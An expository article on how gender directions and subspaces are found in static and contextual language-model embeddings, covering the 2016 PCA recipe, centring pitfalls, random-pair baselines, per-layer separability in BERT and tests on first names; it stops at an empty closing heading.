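# Gender directions and subspaces in the contextual embeddings of transformer language models

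## What a gender direction is and how it was first found

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A gender direction is a vector of length one in that space along which words or contexts that refer to women differ from those that refer to men. "She" lies further along it than "he", "queen" further than "king" and, in many models, "nurse" further than "surgeon". Researchers use gender directions to measure the stereotypes a model has picked up from its training text, and they have tried to weaken those stereotypes by removing the direction from the model's vectors. Researchers developed the idea in 2015 and 2016, before transformers existed, for a simpler kind of vector, and most later work adapts their method.

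### Tokens, layers and embeddings

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT base, a small Google model often studied in this field, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 12 transformer layers and vectors of 768 numbers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). The model looks up a vector for each token, then adds one vector for the token's position and another for which of two input passages the token belongs to. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from the other tokens. Counting the input stage as layer 0, each token has 13 successive vectors, a total of 9,984 numbers.

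A token's contextual embedding at a given layer is its vector at that layer. Neighbouring words influence this vector from layer 1 onwards, but not at layer 0. In BERT, words on both sides of the token influence it. In GPT-type models, as Devlin and colleagues point out, only words to its left do, so a pronoun late in a sentence cannot alter the vector of an earlier noun.

Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, so all the senses of "bank" share one vector. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors of the same word across different sentences in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built on recurrent networks. The vectors grew less alike from the lower layers to the upper ones. In every layer of all three models, a single static vector could explain, on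 average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings.

### Projection, removal and principal components

The dot product of two vectors a and b is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … If b has length one, a · b gives the distance that a reaches along b, with a minus sign if a points the other way. The vector (a · b)b is then the projection of a onto b. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. To remove a direction from a vector, one subtracts the projection:

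a′ = a − (a · b)b

Suppose the gender direction in a three-dimensional space is b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector for "she" is (2, 1, 1). Its dot product with b is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, so its projection onto b is (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting the projection leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1), whose dot product with b is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the vector for "he" is (0.2, −1.4, 2), its dot product with b is −1, and subtracting its projection leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The two words were three units apart along b before the subtraction. Afterward, both have a dot product of 0 with b, but they still differ in the third coordinate.

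Deleting that remaining difference requires removing a second direction, and the two directions together span a subspace. The subspace spanned by a set of directions contains every sum of their multiples, so it is a line for one direction and a plane for two. Its orthogonal complement contains every vector at right angles to every vector in the subspace. Any vector splits in exactly one way into a part in the subspace and a part in the complement, and removing the subspace means keeping only the part in the complement. Removing one direction from a layer of BERT base leaves a complement of 767 dimensions. If the directions that span the subspace are at right angles to each other, one can remove it by subtracting the projection onto each direction in turn. Otherwise, subtracting the second projection puts a little of the first direction back.

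Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions in data. Given a set of vectors whose average is zero, the first principal component is the unit vector along which the sum of their squared projections is largest. Each later component does the same among the directions at right angles to all earlier components. A component's share of the total is its explained variance.

### The recipe of 2016

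The simplest gender direction is the difference between two word vectors. In *Rejecting the gender binary* (October 2015), Ben Schmidt trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". The words most aligned with the resulting direction included "ditzy" and "spunky" at one end and "jerk" at the other. Schmidt then removed the he/she and man/woman differences from every word in the model. Before the removal, "guy" was the 1,826th nearest word to "she"; afterward, it was about the sixth.

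A single pair of words gives only a noisy estimate of the gender direction, though. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, give several reasons why the differences between paired words are not parallel. Some words have other senses: "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. Different pairs also carry different associations, and chance in the word counts adds noise. They therefore pooled ten pairs: three of pronouns (she/he, herself/himself and her/his), two of family terms (mother/father and daughter/son), four of other gendered words (female/male, girl/boy, woman/man and gal/guy) and one of names (Mary/John). To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, then sorted each word by whether it lay closer to the female or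 the male member of a pair. This sorted between 75% (using Mary/John) and 93% (using herself/himself or daughter/son) of the words correctly.

Their material was a word2vec embedding of Google News text with 300 numbers per word. The recipe runs as follows:

1. Scale each word's vector to length one.
2. For each pair, compute the midpoint of the two vectors and subtract it from both.
3. Run PCA on the resulting vectors, two per pair.
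4. Keep the first component as the gender direction, or the first k components as a gender subspace.

PCA does not determine which end of the direction is female, so researchers choose the sign afterwards, for instance by requiring "she" to have a higher projection than "he".

The way the second step centres the vectors can change which direction PCA finds. One passage of the 2016 paper describes PCA on the ten difference vectors, while its formal algorithm centres each pair on its midpoint. The open-source Python library Responsibly, which reimplements the method, follows the midpoint version and includes a code comment describing the other version as a mistake. Suppose two pairs have the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), which agree on the first axis and disagree on the second. Centring on midpoints gives four vectors, (2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5), (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5), whose first principal component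 is the first axis, with 16/17 or 94% of the variance. Standard PCA on the two differences first subtracts their average, (4, 0), which removes what the pairs have in common. That leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is the second axis. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove that vectors centred on pair midpoints already average to zero, so PCA can use them without further subtraction.

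Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one component explains most of the variance, though they give the components' shares only in a bar chart. Ten pairs can produce at most ten components, so some decline from first to last is inevitable. For comparison, they averaged 1,000 draws of ten random vectors, and there the shares declined gradually, with no component standing out. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) adds a stricter control that pairs gendered words with random ones, such as woman with chair, and also concludes that there is roughly one important gender direction.

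The size of that majority is less certain. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated the analysis on static embeddings and found that the first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. They must have used more than ten pairs, since ten components would otherwise explain 100%. They also assume that their difference vectors average to zero across pairs, which male-minus-female differences should not do, so the 48% is not directly comparable with the 2016 chart. The Responsibly library stops with an error if the first component explains less than 50%, as it would here.

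These percentages describe the variation among a handful of chosen pairs, not across the whole embedding. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), a study of cultural associations in text, reports that gender explains 0.57% of the total variance in the same Google News embedding, where even the strongest dimension explains only 3.65%. It also reports a correlation of 0.88 between a word's projection onto the gender direction and its average rating on a gender scale in a survey.

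The method assumes that gender occupies a flat subspace, which its inventors never tested. Vargas and Cotterell saw no prior reason to expect this of a complex social phenomenon, so they built a version that can find curved structure and tried it with five kinds of curvature. It performed about the same as the flat version on tests of association, professional stereotypes and word similarity. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for static embeddings.

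### Why context makes the task harder

A static embedding has one vector for "she" and one for "he", so a researcher can find a gender direction by subtracting one from the other. BERT base produces a different vector for "she" in each sentence and at each layer, so the researcher has to choose which vectors to compare.

One way to find a gender direction in contextual embeddings is to hold the sentence fixed. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, sampled sentences from English news that contained a word from the 2016 pairs, swapped that word for its partner, ran both versions through ELMo and took the difference. A single component again dominated, though by less than in static embeddings. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) instead averages each word's vectors over 6,000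 contexts, then applies the recipe to large language models. An average is stable, but Ethayarajh's 5% shows how much a single vector per word leaves out. Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, used a third method for each of BERT's layers, putting many words of the same gender into one passage so that the context matches their gender.

Each layer has its own space, so the analysis must be repeated for each one, and a direction found at layer 3 may not mean the same thing at layer 9. BERT also splits words missing from its vocabulary into pieces, which leaves no single vector to project. Basta and colleagues chose ELMo to avoid this problem.

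The vectors in a layer also tend to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2's last layer, two random words have an average cosine similarity close to 1. A raw projection onto a gender direction can therefore include a large offset that every word shares, so zero may not separate female from male. Subtracting within pairs cancels this offset, which is another reason to centre. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their static embedding, where "male" and "female" both projected to the female side, with "female" further along.

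Context can give gender to a word that has none. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), an early study of ELMo, took 400 sentences containing a gendered word, swapped the gender, and compared the vectors of the unchanged occupation words across the two versions. In a sentence like "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", the vector for "secretary" changes with the pronoun. The paper finds two principal components in these differences, where the static GloVe embedding has one, and interprets them as gender from the context and gender attached to the occupation itself. A description of what a gender direction encodes therefore has to specify which kind of gender is involved.

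### Five things that "gender" can mean

The first of these is part of a word's meaning. "Mother" is female by definition, whether or not it refers to anyone. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, call this lexical gender and give the example "Every son loves his parents", where "son" is male but refers to no particular person.

The pronoun "she" usually refers to a person and marks that person as female, which Cao and Daumé call referential gender. A person's referential gender may vary, as with some men who perform drag and are called "she" on stage and "he" off stage.

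First names are gendered by custom but have no natural counterparts of the other gender. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) paired ten female names with ten male names at random and recovered a direction that ranked words much as the direction from ordinary word pairs does, with "homemaker" on the female side and "policeman" on the male. Names can therefore replace ordinary word pairs in finding the direction, but a researcher studying names should not use them to define it. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* drops Mary/John from the list of pairs for that reason.

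A word's stereotypical gender is the gender people expect of the person it describes. Cao and Daumé note that many English speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will assume the cousin is a woman, although neither noun is female by definition. Most concern about bias in embeddings is about this sense of gender. When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the she/he difference, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male one.

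Grammatical gender is a noun class that governs agreement. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that many languages assign it to inanimate nouns too; Spanish "mesa" (table), for example, is feminine. English has little or no grammatical gender, so work on English can ignore it, but *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) has to separate a grammatical gender direction from a semantic one in Spanish and French.

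None of these senses corresponds exactly to another, and the standard method mixes them from the start. The ten word pairs used in 2016 include pronouns, nouns that are gendered by definition and one pair of names. Researchers then use the resulting direction to measure stereotypes about professions. The direction's usefulness for this shows that the senses overlap in text, but they are still distinct. A direction that perfectly separates "mother" from "father" may do worse on names or on the person a pronoun refers to.

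Nearly all of these studies also treat gender as binary. Cao and Daumé observe that much of the work on gender bias in language processing does the same, usually without stating it. Using gendered word pairs builds in this assumption, because the direction is whatever separates the two words in each pair. The pairs leave out singular "they" and newer pronouns such as "ze". If one projects these pronouns onto the direction anyway, a value in the middle is ambiguous, because a word for a non-binary person and a word with no gender at all, like "table", could have the same value. According to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), models have performed consistently worse on non-binary pronouns than on "she" and "he". A gender direction built in the usual way cannot show why, because it measures only the contrast between female and male words.

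## How much of the difference between paired words one direction explains

Explained variance is the oldest evidence on how many dimensions gender occupies in an embedding. If "she" differs from "he" exactly as "mother" differs from "father", the two differences are parallel and one direction accounts for both. The further the differences are from parallel, the less any single direction can explain. Researchers therefore run PCA on a set of gendered pairs and measure how much more variance the first component explains than each of the others.

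### What the percentage measures

If the differences between paired words all have the same length, and PCA is run after centring each pair on its midpoint, the share of variance explained by the first component equals the average of cos²θ, where θ is the angle between a pair's difference and the component. If the lengths vary, longer differences get more weight in the average. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this in their chart by scaling every difference to length one.

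A share of 100% means that every difference is parallel to the component. A share of 50% corresponds to a typical angle of 45°, so even a component that explains most of the variance can be only loosely aligned with the individual differences. Two differences that each lie 45° from the gender direction, and whose remaining parts are perpendicular to each other, are 60° apart. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* reports first-component shares of 32–42% for four generative models, which correspond to angles of roughly 50° to 56°.

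The percentage also doesn't depend on how large the differences are, so halving the distance between every female word and its male partner would leave it unchanged. A high percentage for the first component shows that the differences lie along similar directions, but it doesn't measure how strongly a model encodes gender or how biased the model is.

### One component or two in ELMo

Two 2019 studies compared ELMo's vectors before and after swapping gendered words, and found different numbers of dominant components. Basta and colleagues took the difference at the gendered word itself and found one. When they repeated the analysis with random words, the share of the variance explained declined smoothly from one component to the next. They show these shares only in a bar chart, without percentages.

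The percentage that the first component explains does not depend on the size of the differences, so its smaller lead in ELMo than in static embeddings is not evidence for Basta and colleagues' suggestion that ELMo may be less biased. Their other measurements bear on bias more directly, but the results are mixed. The average absolute cosine similarity between profession words and the gender direction was 0.03 in ELMo, against 0.08 in the static Google News embedding. When they sorted strongly gendered words into two clusters, the clusters matched the words' gender 70.1% of the time, against 99.9% for static embeddings. But the share of stereotypically male or female professions among a profession's nearest neighbours correlated more strongly with that profession's own bias in ELMo, at 0.89, against 0.774 for static embeddings.

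*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* reports two components for differences taken at the occupation words, which the swap left in place. To interpret them, the authors projected occupation words from a few sentence pairs onto both. The first component, which they call contextual gender, separated sentences with "he" from sentences with "she". The second, which they call occupational gender, put "lawyer" and "developer" on one side and "cashier" and "nurse" on the other.

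Subtracting the "he" version of a sentence from the "she" version cancels whatever "nurse" carries in every sentence, so it is not obvious how occupational gender could appear in this analysis. The second component can only reflect variation in how the swap affects the words. For example, changing "he" to "she" might push "nurse" slightly one way and "lawyer" slightly the other. The evidence that this direction also sorts the occupations by stereotype is a plot of a handful of sentences. The study also has no random-word baseline, so it is hard to say how large a second component to expect by chance.

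In the same study, a classifier trained to recover the pronoun's gender from the occupation word's vector was right for 95.1% of male contexts and 80.6% of female ones, so the occupation word's vector contains information about the pronoun's gender. The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy doesn't show how many directions encode gender. The lower accuracy for female contexts may come from ELMo's training text, which has 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones.

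The other result concerns a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. On sentences without grammatical clues, it scored 29.6 points higher when the pronoun matched the occupation's stereotype than when it did not. Neutralising the embeddings, partly by averaging the ELMo vectors from the original and swapped sentences, reduced the gap to 11.1 points. Averaging cancels the gender that comes from context but leaves any stereotype an occupation word carries in both versions, which would explain the remaining gap. But the system also used GloVe vectors, so this is only indirect evidence for a separate occupational component.

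The two studies' counts conflict less than they seem to, because one study measured the difference at the gendered word and the other at the occupation word. The difference at the gendered word includes everything that distinguishes "she" from "he" as words, and much of that is the same in every sentence. Embeddings of the occupation word differ only in what the model has carried over from the context, which can vary with the occupation and the sentence.

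The choice of position matters even more in transformers. At layer 0, before context has any influence, the difference is already large at the pronoun but zero at an occupation word. In a GPT-type model, an occupation word that comes before the pronoun shows no difference at any layer, so researchers have to put the pronoun first to measure contextual gender.

### Why the analysis needs random pairs

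Ten pairs give at most ten components, so the first must explain at least 10% of the variance even if the pairs have nothing in common. With two pairs, the minimum is 50%. Chance similarities between pairs raise the first component's share slightly above the minimum. For ten random vectors of length one in 300 dimensions, the comparison that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, the first component explains roughly 13% and the last roughly 7%. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors are closer to perpendicular, and the first component's share falls to about 11%.

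Random vectors are a weak baseline because real embeddings do not fill their space evenly, so differences between unrelated words may also favour certain directions. Random word pairs from the same model and layer give a fairer comparison. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* reports this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, using ten random word pairs, but not for its other three models. In the Llama baseline, each component's share also declines gradually. The missing baseline matters most for Mistral-7B, where the first component stands out less and the authors think two components may capture gender better than one. Without random pairs from Mistral, one cannot tell whether its second component is unusually large.

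*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* has the most thorough set of controls, although its procedure is slightly different. It projects the whole GloVe vocabulary onto the subspace spanned by ten pair differences and measures how the vocabulary varies within that subspace. With gendered pairs, the first singular value was almost twice the second. The variation along each direction is the square of its singular value, so the first direction carried nearly four times as much variation as the second. There was no comparable drop with pairs of random words or with random vectors.

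The pairs of one gendered word and one random word showed a smaller drop. Part of the first direction's dominance therefore comes from having gendered words in the list, whether or not each is paired with its counterpart.

A baseline of random pairs would also help in interpreting the later components. Kresin and colleagues report no such baseline for their static embeddings, so components two to five might capture further aspects of gender or other differences between paired words such as "gal" and "guy".

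Kresin and colleagues removed each component on its own. Removing the first reduced the average projection of neutral words onto the gender direction almost to zero, while removing any other had a negligible effect. This is nearly inevitable if the gender direction is roughly the first component, because the other components are perpendicular to it. They also used the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two groups of words lie to female and male words. Removing any single component did not change its score much, so a component's share of the variance was a poor predictor of its share of the measured association.

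### How subtracting the average can delete gender

Standard PCA on pair differences subtracts the average difference, which is what researchers want to find. The explained variance can hide this mistake. Suppose three pairs have the differences (2, 0.5), (2, 0) and (2, −0.5). Subtracting their average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 0.5), (0, 0) and (0, −0.5). The first component then explains all the remaining variance, but it lies along the second axis and misses the difference the pairs share.

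| Input to PCA | First component | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Differences, with no subtraction | First axis | 96% |
| Differences, minus their average | Second axis | 100% |
| Both words of each pair, centred on the pair's midpoint | First axis | 96% |

The faulty analysis produces the highest percentage, so a researcher who looks only at explained variance will not notice the mistake. A simple check is the cosine similarity between the first component and the average difference. A value near 1 or −1 means the analysis has kept the shared shift.

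Midpoint centring avoids the problem because the centred vectors already average to zero. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes another solution, reversing the sign of each difference at random. In the example, reversing only the second difference makes the first axis the first component again, with 96% of the variance. The method fails completely only if every difference gets the same sign, which has a 1 in 4 chance of happening with three pairs and 1 in 512 with ten.

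*VERB* (2021), a tool for visualising debiasing methods, comes with the correct advice that difference vectors need no centring. This advice is easy to misapply because a standard PCA routine will centre the vectors unless the user prevents it. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, offers both PCA on midpoint-centred pairs and PCA on the raw differences. These can return different directions from the same data, depending on whether the second option subtracts the average.

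Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider the extreme case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The average difference is then that vector, but the differences have no variance, so the first component from PCA on them is undefined. They also compared the two methods on a Llama chat model, using pairs of answers that did or did not show one of seven behaviours, such as refusal or wealth-seeking. For all seven, adding the average difference to the model's activations produced the intended answer more often than adding the first component did, by 6 to 48 percentage points. None of the behaviours concerns gender, but the arithmetic of the extreme case also applies to gendered word pairs.

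In real data, some pairs usually differ more than others along the shared direction, so subtracting the average difference doesn't remove that direction completely. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, measured how much remains, using pairs of responses that differed in whether the model called an external tool. The eight components they kept after the subtraction contained 43.0% of the average difference's squared length for Llama-3.2-3B, 62.1% for Qwen3-4B and 79.6% for Gemma-3-4B. In Llama, putting the average difference back as one of the eight directions raised the accuracy of the model's decisions about tools from 65.6% to 66.8%.

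He et al. subtract the average because what all their pairs share may be format or tone. This argument is reasonable for long responses but much weaker for "she" and "he" in otherwise identical sentences, where the shared part is mostly what the researcher is looking for.

*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* does not specify the order of subtraction in its ELMo study of occupation words. However, its first component separated male from female contexts, so the analysis probably preserved the shared shift.

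### How the choice of words changes the result

Even with correct centring, the result depends on which words are used and how they are paired. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested the pairing in *Bad Seeds*. They trained static embeddings on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from 2016 and ran PCA with the gendered pairs from the 2016 recipe. One component dominated, as usual. When they shuffled the same words so that a female word could be paired with any of the male words, the dominant component disappeared. They found similar instability in the Google News embedding.

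Shuffling has this effect because subtracting one word of a well-matched pair from the other cancels almost everything except gender. "Mother" and "father" are both parents, so the difference between them contains little about parenthood. The difference between "mother" and "guy" contains parenthood and slang as well as gender, and these extra differences vary from pair to pair. The first component is therefore large partly because the pairs were well chosen. Even with properly matched pairs, the component picked up some of the newspaper's subject matter. "Herself" and "pregnant" were at the female end, while "baseball", "pitching" and the surname of a New York pitcher were at the male end with "his" and "himself".

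The percentage can also be higher when the pairs are matched less well. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled pairs for social class, such as richest/poorest, the first component explained more variance. They also generated many artificial word sets, and the more alike two sets were on average, the less variance the first component explained (a correlation of −0.67). Comparing percentages across concepts, or across word lists for the same concept, is therefore risky.

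The angles between pairs also affect which gender a word is assigned. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) used the ten pairs for which one component explains most of the variance in the Google News embedding, and assigned a gender to 320 professions with each pair separately. "Surgeon" came out male with she/he and female with woman/man. Only about a quarter of the professions received the same gender from all ten pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored 0.42 when professions were projected onto differences of length one. Two differences 60° apart can easily disagree about a word that is close to neutral on the direction they share. Pooling the pairs gives a more stable answer, but it still depends on which pairs are included.

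With contextual embeddings, researchers must also choose which type of word to use, such as names or pronouns. Antoniak and Mimno cite a 2019 study by Sedoc and Ungar in which names and pronouns produced different subspaces, some of which captured age instead of gender. Antoniak and Mimno used only static embeddings in their own experiments, though they expected the results to extend to contextual ones.

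Recent studies mostly deal with word choice by selecting less noisy data. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch BERT model, starts from 60 gendered pairs and excludes ambiguous forms, because their other meanings would add noise to the direction. It also uses 200 occurrences of each word, so that common words do not outweigh rare ones. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) treats the surrounding sentences as another source of noise. It estimates grammatical gender directions from inanimate nouns in both controlled and natural sentences, and applies the same estimation methods to each to separate the effect of the sentences from the effect of the method.

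## How well a direction separates female from male words and names

Explained variance measures only how each gendered word differs from its partner. Researchers often want to apply a gender direction to words that have no partner, such as first names and job titles, and a high percentage doesn't guarantee that this will work. Suppose two female words lie at 3 and 1 along a direction, and their male partners lie at 2 and 0. Each female word is one unit beyond its partner, so the direction explains all the variance between partners. But the best single cut-off sorts only three of the four words correctly. To find out how well a direction sorts individual words, researchers have to test it on words they did not use to find it.

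### Scoring a direction at each level of BERT

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran such a test on BERT, at the input stage and after each of the 12 layers. To find the directions, they wrote two versions of one passage, identical except that the gendered words are all female in one and all male in the other. They used 11 gendered pairs, nine from the 2016 list plus queen/king and aunt/uncle. They favoured words with few other meanings, and found that longer lists made the main directions harder to identify.

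At every position in the passage and in every layer, they subtracted the female version's vector from the male version's. This included neutral words, whose differences are zero at layer 0 but not in later layers, where the gendered words around them can shift their vectors. They then ran PCA on each layer's differences and kept the first two components. They do not say whether the PCA subtracted the average difference. Doing so can remove the shared gender shift, though at layer 0 the zeros from neutral words would preserve part of it.

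Bhardwaj and colleagues define gender separability as the accuracy of a rule that sorts words using a direction l and a threshold c. The rule labels a word with vector x male if x · l is at least c, and female otherwise. If PCA returns the direction with its female end positive, the two labels swap. All the vectors in a layer share an offset, so the two groups may divide far from zero, and c can be set wherever they do. The score depends only on which side of c each word falls, so a word just past the threshold counts as much as one far beyond it.

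For each component at each level, the authors searched for the c that gave the highest accuracy on 222 female/male pairs, such as actress/actor and sororal/fraternal. They applied the same c to 404 female and 595 male words from a different list, such as "ballerina", "chatelaine", "baron" and "barman". The first component separated these test words well at every level, and the second did about as well in the middle layers. The authors show the scores in a chart, without percentages.

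The success of the second component raised the question of whether gender needs two dimensions, so the paper compared each layer's components with the first component of layer 0. The first components of all later layers had a high cosine similarity to it. Chance does not explain this, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude. The second components became more similar to the layer 0 direction in the middle layers, where they also separated words well. The paper concluded that later layers mostly pass on the gender information already present at the input, that the second component adds hardly anything to it, and that one direction per layer is enough. Its debiasing method therefore removes one direction from each layer in turn.

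### What a high score has to beat

The test list contains more male words than female ones, so a rule that labels every word male would score 59.6%. The threshold comes from lists of equal size, which makes such a rule unlikely, but the uneven test list still distorts the scores. A rule that is right for 90% of male words and 60% of female words scores 77.9%, while one with those figures reversed scores 72.1%. The average of the accuracies for female and male words is a fairer summary, and it is 75% in both cases.

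An older example shows that plain accuracy can mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell gender-specific words from neutral ones, starting from 218 gender-specific words in a vocabulary of 26,377. Its accuracy was well over 99%, but labeling every word neutral would have been 99.2% accurate. The classifier scored 0.627 out of 1 on the F-score, a stricter measure that combines the share of flagged words that are gender-specific with the share of gender-specific words that the classifier flags.

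The size of the test also limits how precisely we can compare layers or components. With 999 words and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error from sampling words is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a gap of a point or two between the first and second components means little. The paper does not report scores for random directions, which would show how far above chance the second component is outside the middle layers.

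Spelling may also help separate the words. Many of the test words are rare, so BERT is likely to split them into pieces, and endings such as "-ess" and "-man" reveal gender even to a system that has never seen the whole word. Bhardwaj and colleagues partly addressed this by training a small neural network to predict gender from the pieces alone, without BERT's vectors. Classifiers that used BERT's vectors did better, so those vectors contain gender information beyond the spelling. But those classifiers were neural networks with access to the whole vector, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the separability along a single direction comes from spelling.

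A rule with a single threshold also has to label every word female or male, including neutral words like "guest" and "owner". Neural classifiers trained only on female and male words labelled 80% to 87% of neutral words male, depending on the layer. This is probably because English often marks the female word, as in "actress" or "baroness", and leaves the male word looking like any other noun. Because of this skew, a projection on the male side of the threshold is weak evidence that BERT treats a word as male. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem in their static embedding by using a separate classifier to decide whether a word was gendered, so the she/he projection only had to show which gender the word leaned towards.

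### Why two separating components can come from one direction

The first two components of a PCA are always at right angles, and both can separate female from male words when the true difference is a single direction running diagonally between them. Separation on both components therefore doesn't show that gender occupies two dimensions.

Suppose the average female word lies at (1, 1) and the average male word at (−1, −1). Individual words scatter around these averages independently on each axis, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On either axis alone, each average lies one standard deviation from a threshold at zero, so the rule is right for 84% of words. On the diagonal through the two averages, each lies √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations from the threshold, and the accuracy rises to 92%.

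| Direction | Female average | Male average | Words sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 1 | −1 | 84% |
| Second axis | 1 | −1 | 84% |
| Diagonal through both averages | 1.41 | −1.41 | 92% |
| The other diagonal | 0 | 0 | 50% |

All the gender information in this example lies along one diagonal, and the direction at right angles to it separates female from male words no better than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues could therefore be right that one dimension is enough, even though two components separate the words. However, that dimension would not be the first component, which they chose to represent gender.

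In the middle layers, the layer 0 direction's rising cosine similarity to the second component suggests that PCA has split one gender direction between two components. The squares of a direction's cosine similarities to two perpendicular components add up to at most 1, so if the layer 0 direction has a similarity of 0.6 to a layer's second component, its similarity to the first cannot exceed 0.8. If both similarities are 0.7, the layer 0 direction lies almost entirely in the plane of the two components, halfway between them. Such a split supports the authors' view that the second component contains little new information, but it counts against keeping only the first.

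Bhardwaj and colleagues scored the two components separately but did not test them together. A joint test would train a linear classifier on both projections and compare its accuracy with that of the first component alone. If accuracy did not improve, the first component would be enough to sort these words. In the example above, the joint classifier would reach 92%, and its weights would show that the diagonal was the best direction.

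Even a joint test can't show how many dimensions gender occupies, because a linear classifier with two classes applies a threshold along a single direction, however many coordinates it uses. Suppose half the gendered words are pronouns, with averages at (2, 0) for female and (−2, 0) for male, and the other half are names, with averages at (0, 2) and (0, −2). The scatter is the same as before. The overall female and male averages are again (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the diagonal through them again sorts 92% of words correctly. But here gender occupies two dimensions. On the other diagonal, female pronouns lie on the positive side and female names on the negative side. A threshold there sorts the mixed list no better than chance, yet it would sort either type alone with 92% accuracy.

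Bhardwaj and colleagues give one score for their whole list, which mixes family terms, titles, occupations and physical descriptions. Their evidence fits a single gender direction in each layer but does not rule out several directions for different kinds of words. Only separate scores for each type of word would distinguish these two cases.

### Carrying the direction over to first names

First names are a harder test, because nothing in a name's definition makes it female or male. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues used names to check gender directions in four generative models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They applied the 2016 recipe to nine of its ten word pairs, leaving out Mary/John so that no name helped define the direction. For each word, they used 3,000 Wikipedia sentences that contained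 it and 3,000 that contained its partner, in which they replaced the partner with the word.

The first component explained the least variance in Mistral (31.6%) and the most in Phi (41.9%), compared with 17.7% for the random pairs in Llama. The second component explained 16% to 17% in three of the models but 21.7% in Mistral, so the authors wanted to check directly which component encoded gender.

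They chose 470 first names from American records, covering names common among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and labelled each one female or male according to which gender used it more often. To get a vector for each name, they took 240 Wikipedia sentences that originally contained one of 24 other names or spellings from the same set, half female and half male, and put each of the 470 names into every sentence. All the names had the same contexts, so a stray "she" could not affect some names and not others. They then trained classifiers on 70% of the names and tested them on the other 30%, using five random splits.

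The classifiers received either a name's full embedding or a single number, its dot product with one direction. The random direction in the comparison comes from pairs of unrelated words. These are the average accuracies for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier:

| Model | Full embedding | First component | Second component | Average of the two components | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
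| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 64.0% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 63.3% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Of the 470 names, 255 are mostly female, so always guessing "female" would score about 54%. The first component clearly beats this in all four models. The second component and the random direction mostly do not, though Mistral's second component may be an exception. The first component was derived from pronouns and gendered nouns, so its success on names is good evidence that gender in those words and gender in names share at least part of a direction. Explained variance was a poor guide to accuracy, as Phi's first component has the highest share of the variance but the second-lowest accuracy.

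Some errors are inevitable because each name is labeled either female or male, even if both women and men use it. A name counts as female even if only 51% of its bearers are women. For 109 of the 470 names, between 10% and 90% of the bearers are women. These ambiguous names are unevenly spread across the four groups, making up 33 of the 90 Asian names but only 2 of the 67 Hispanic ones. The paper reports a single accuracy for all the names, so it is unclear whether the direction works equally well for each group.

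### Why one number can beat the full embedding

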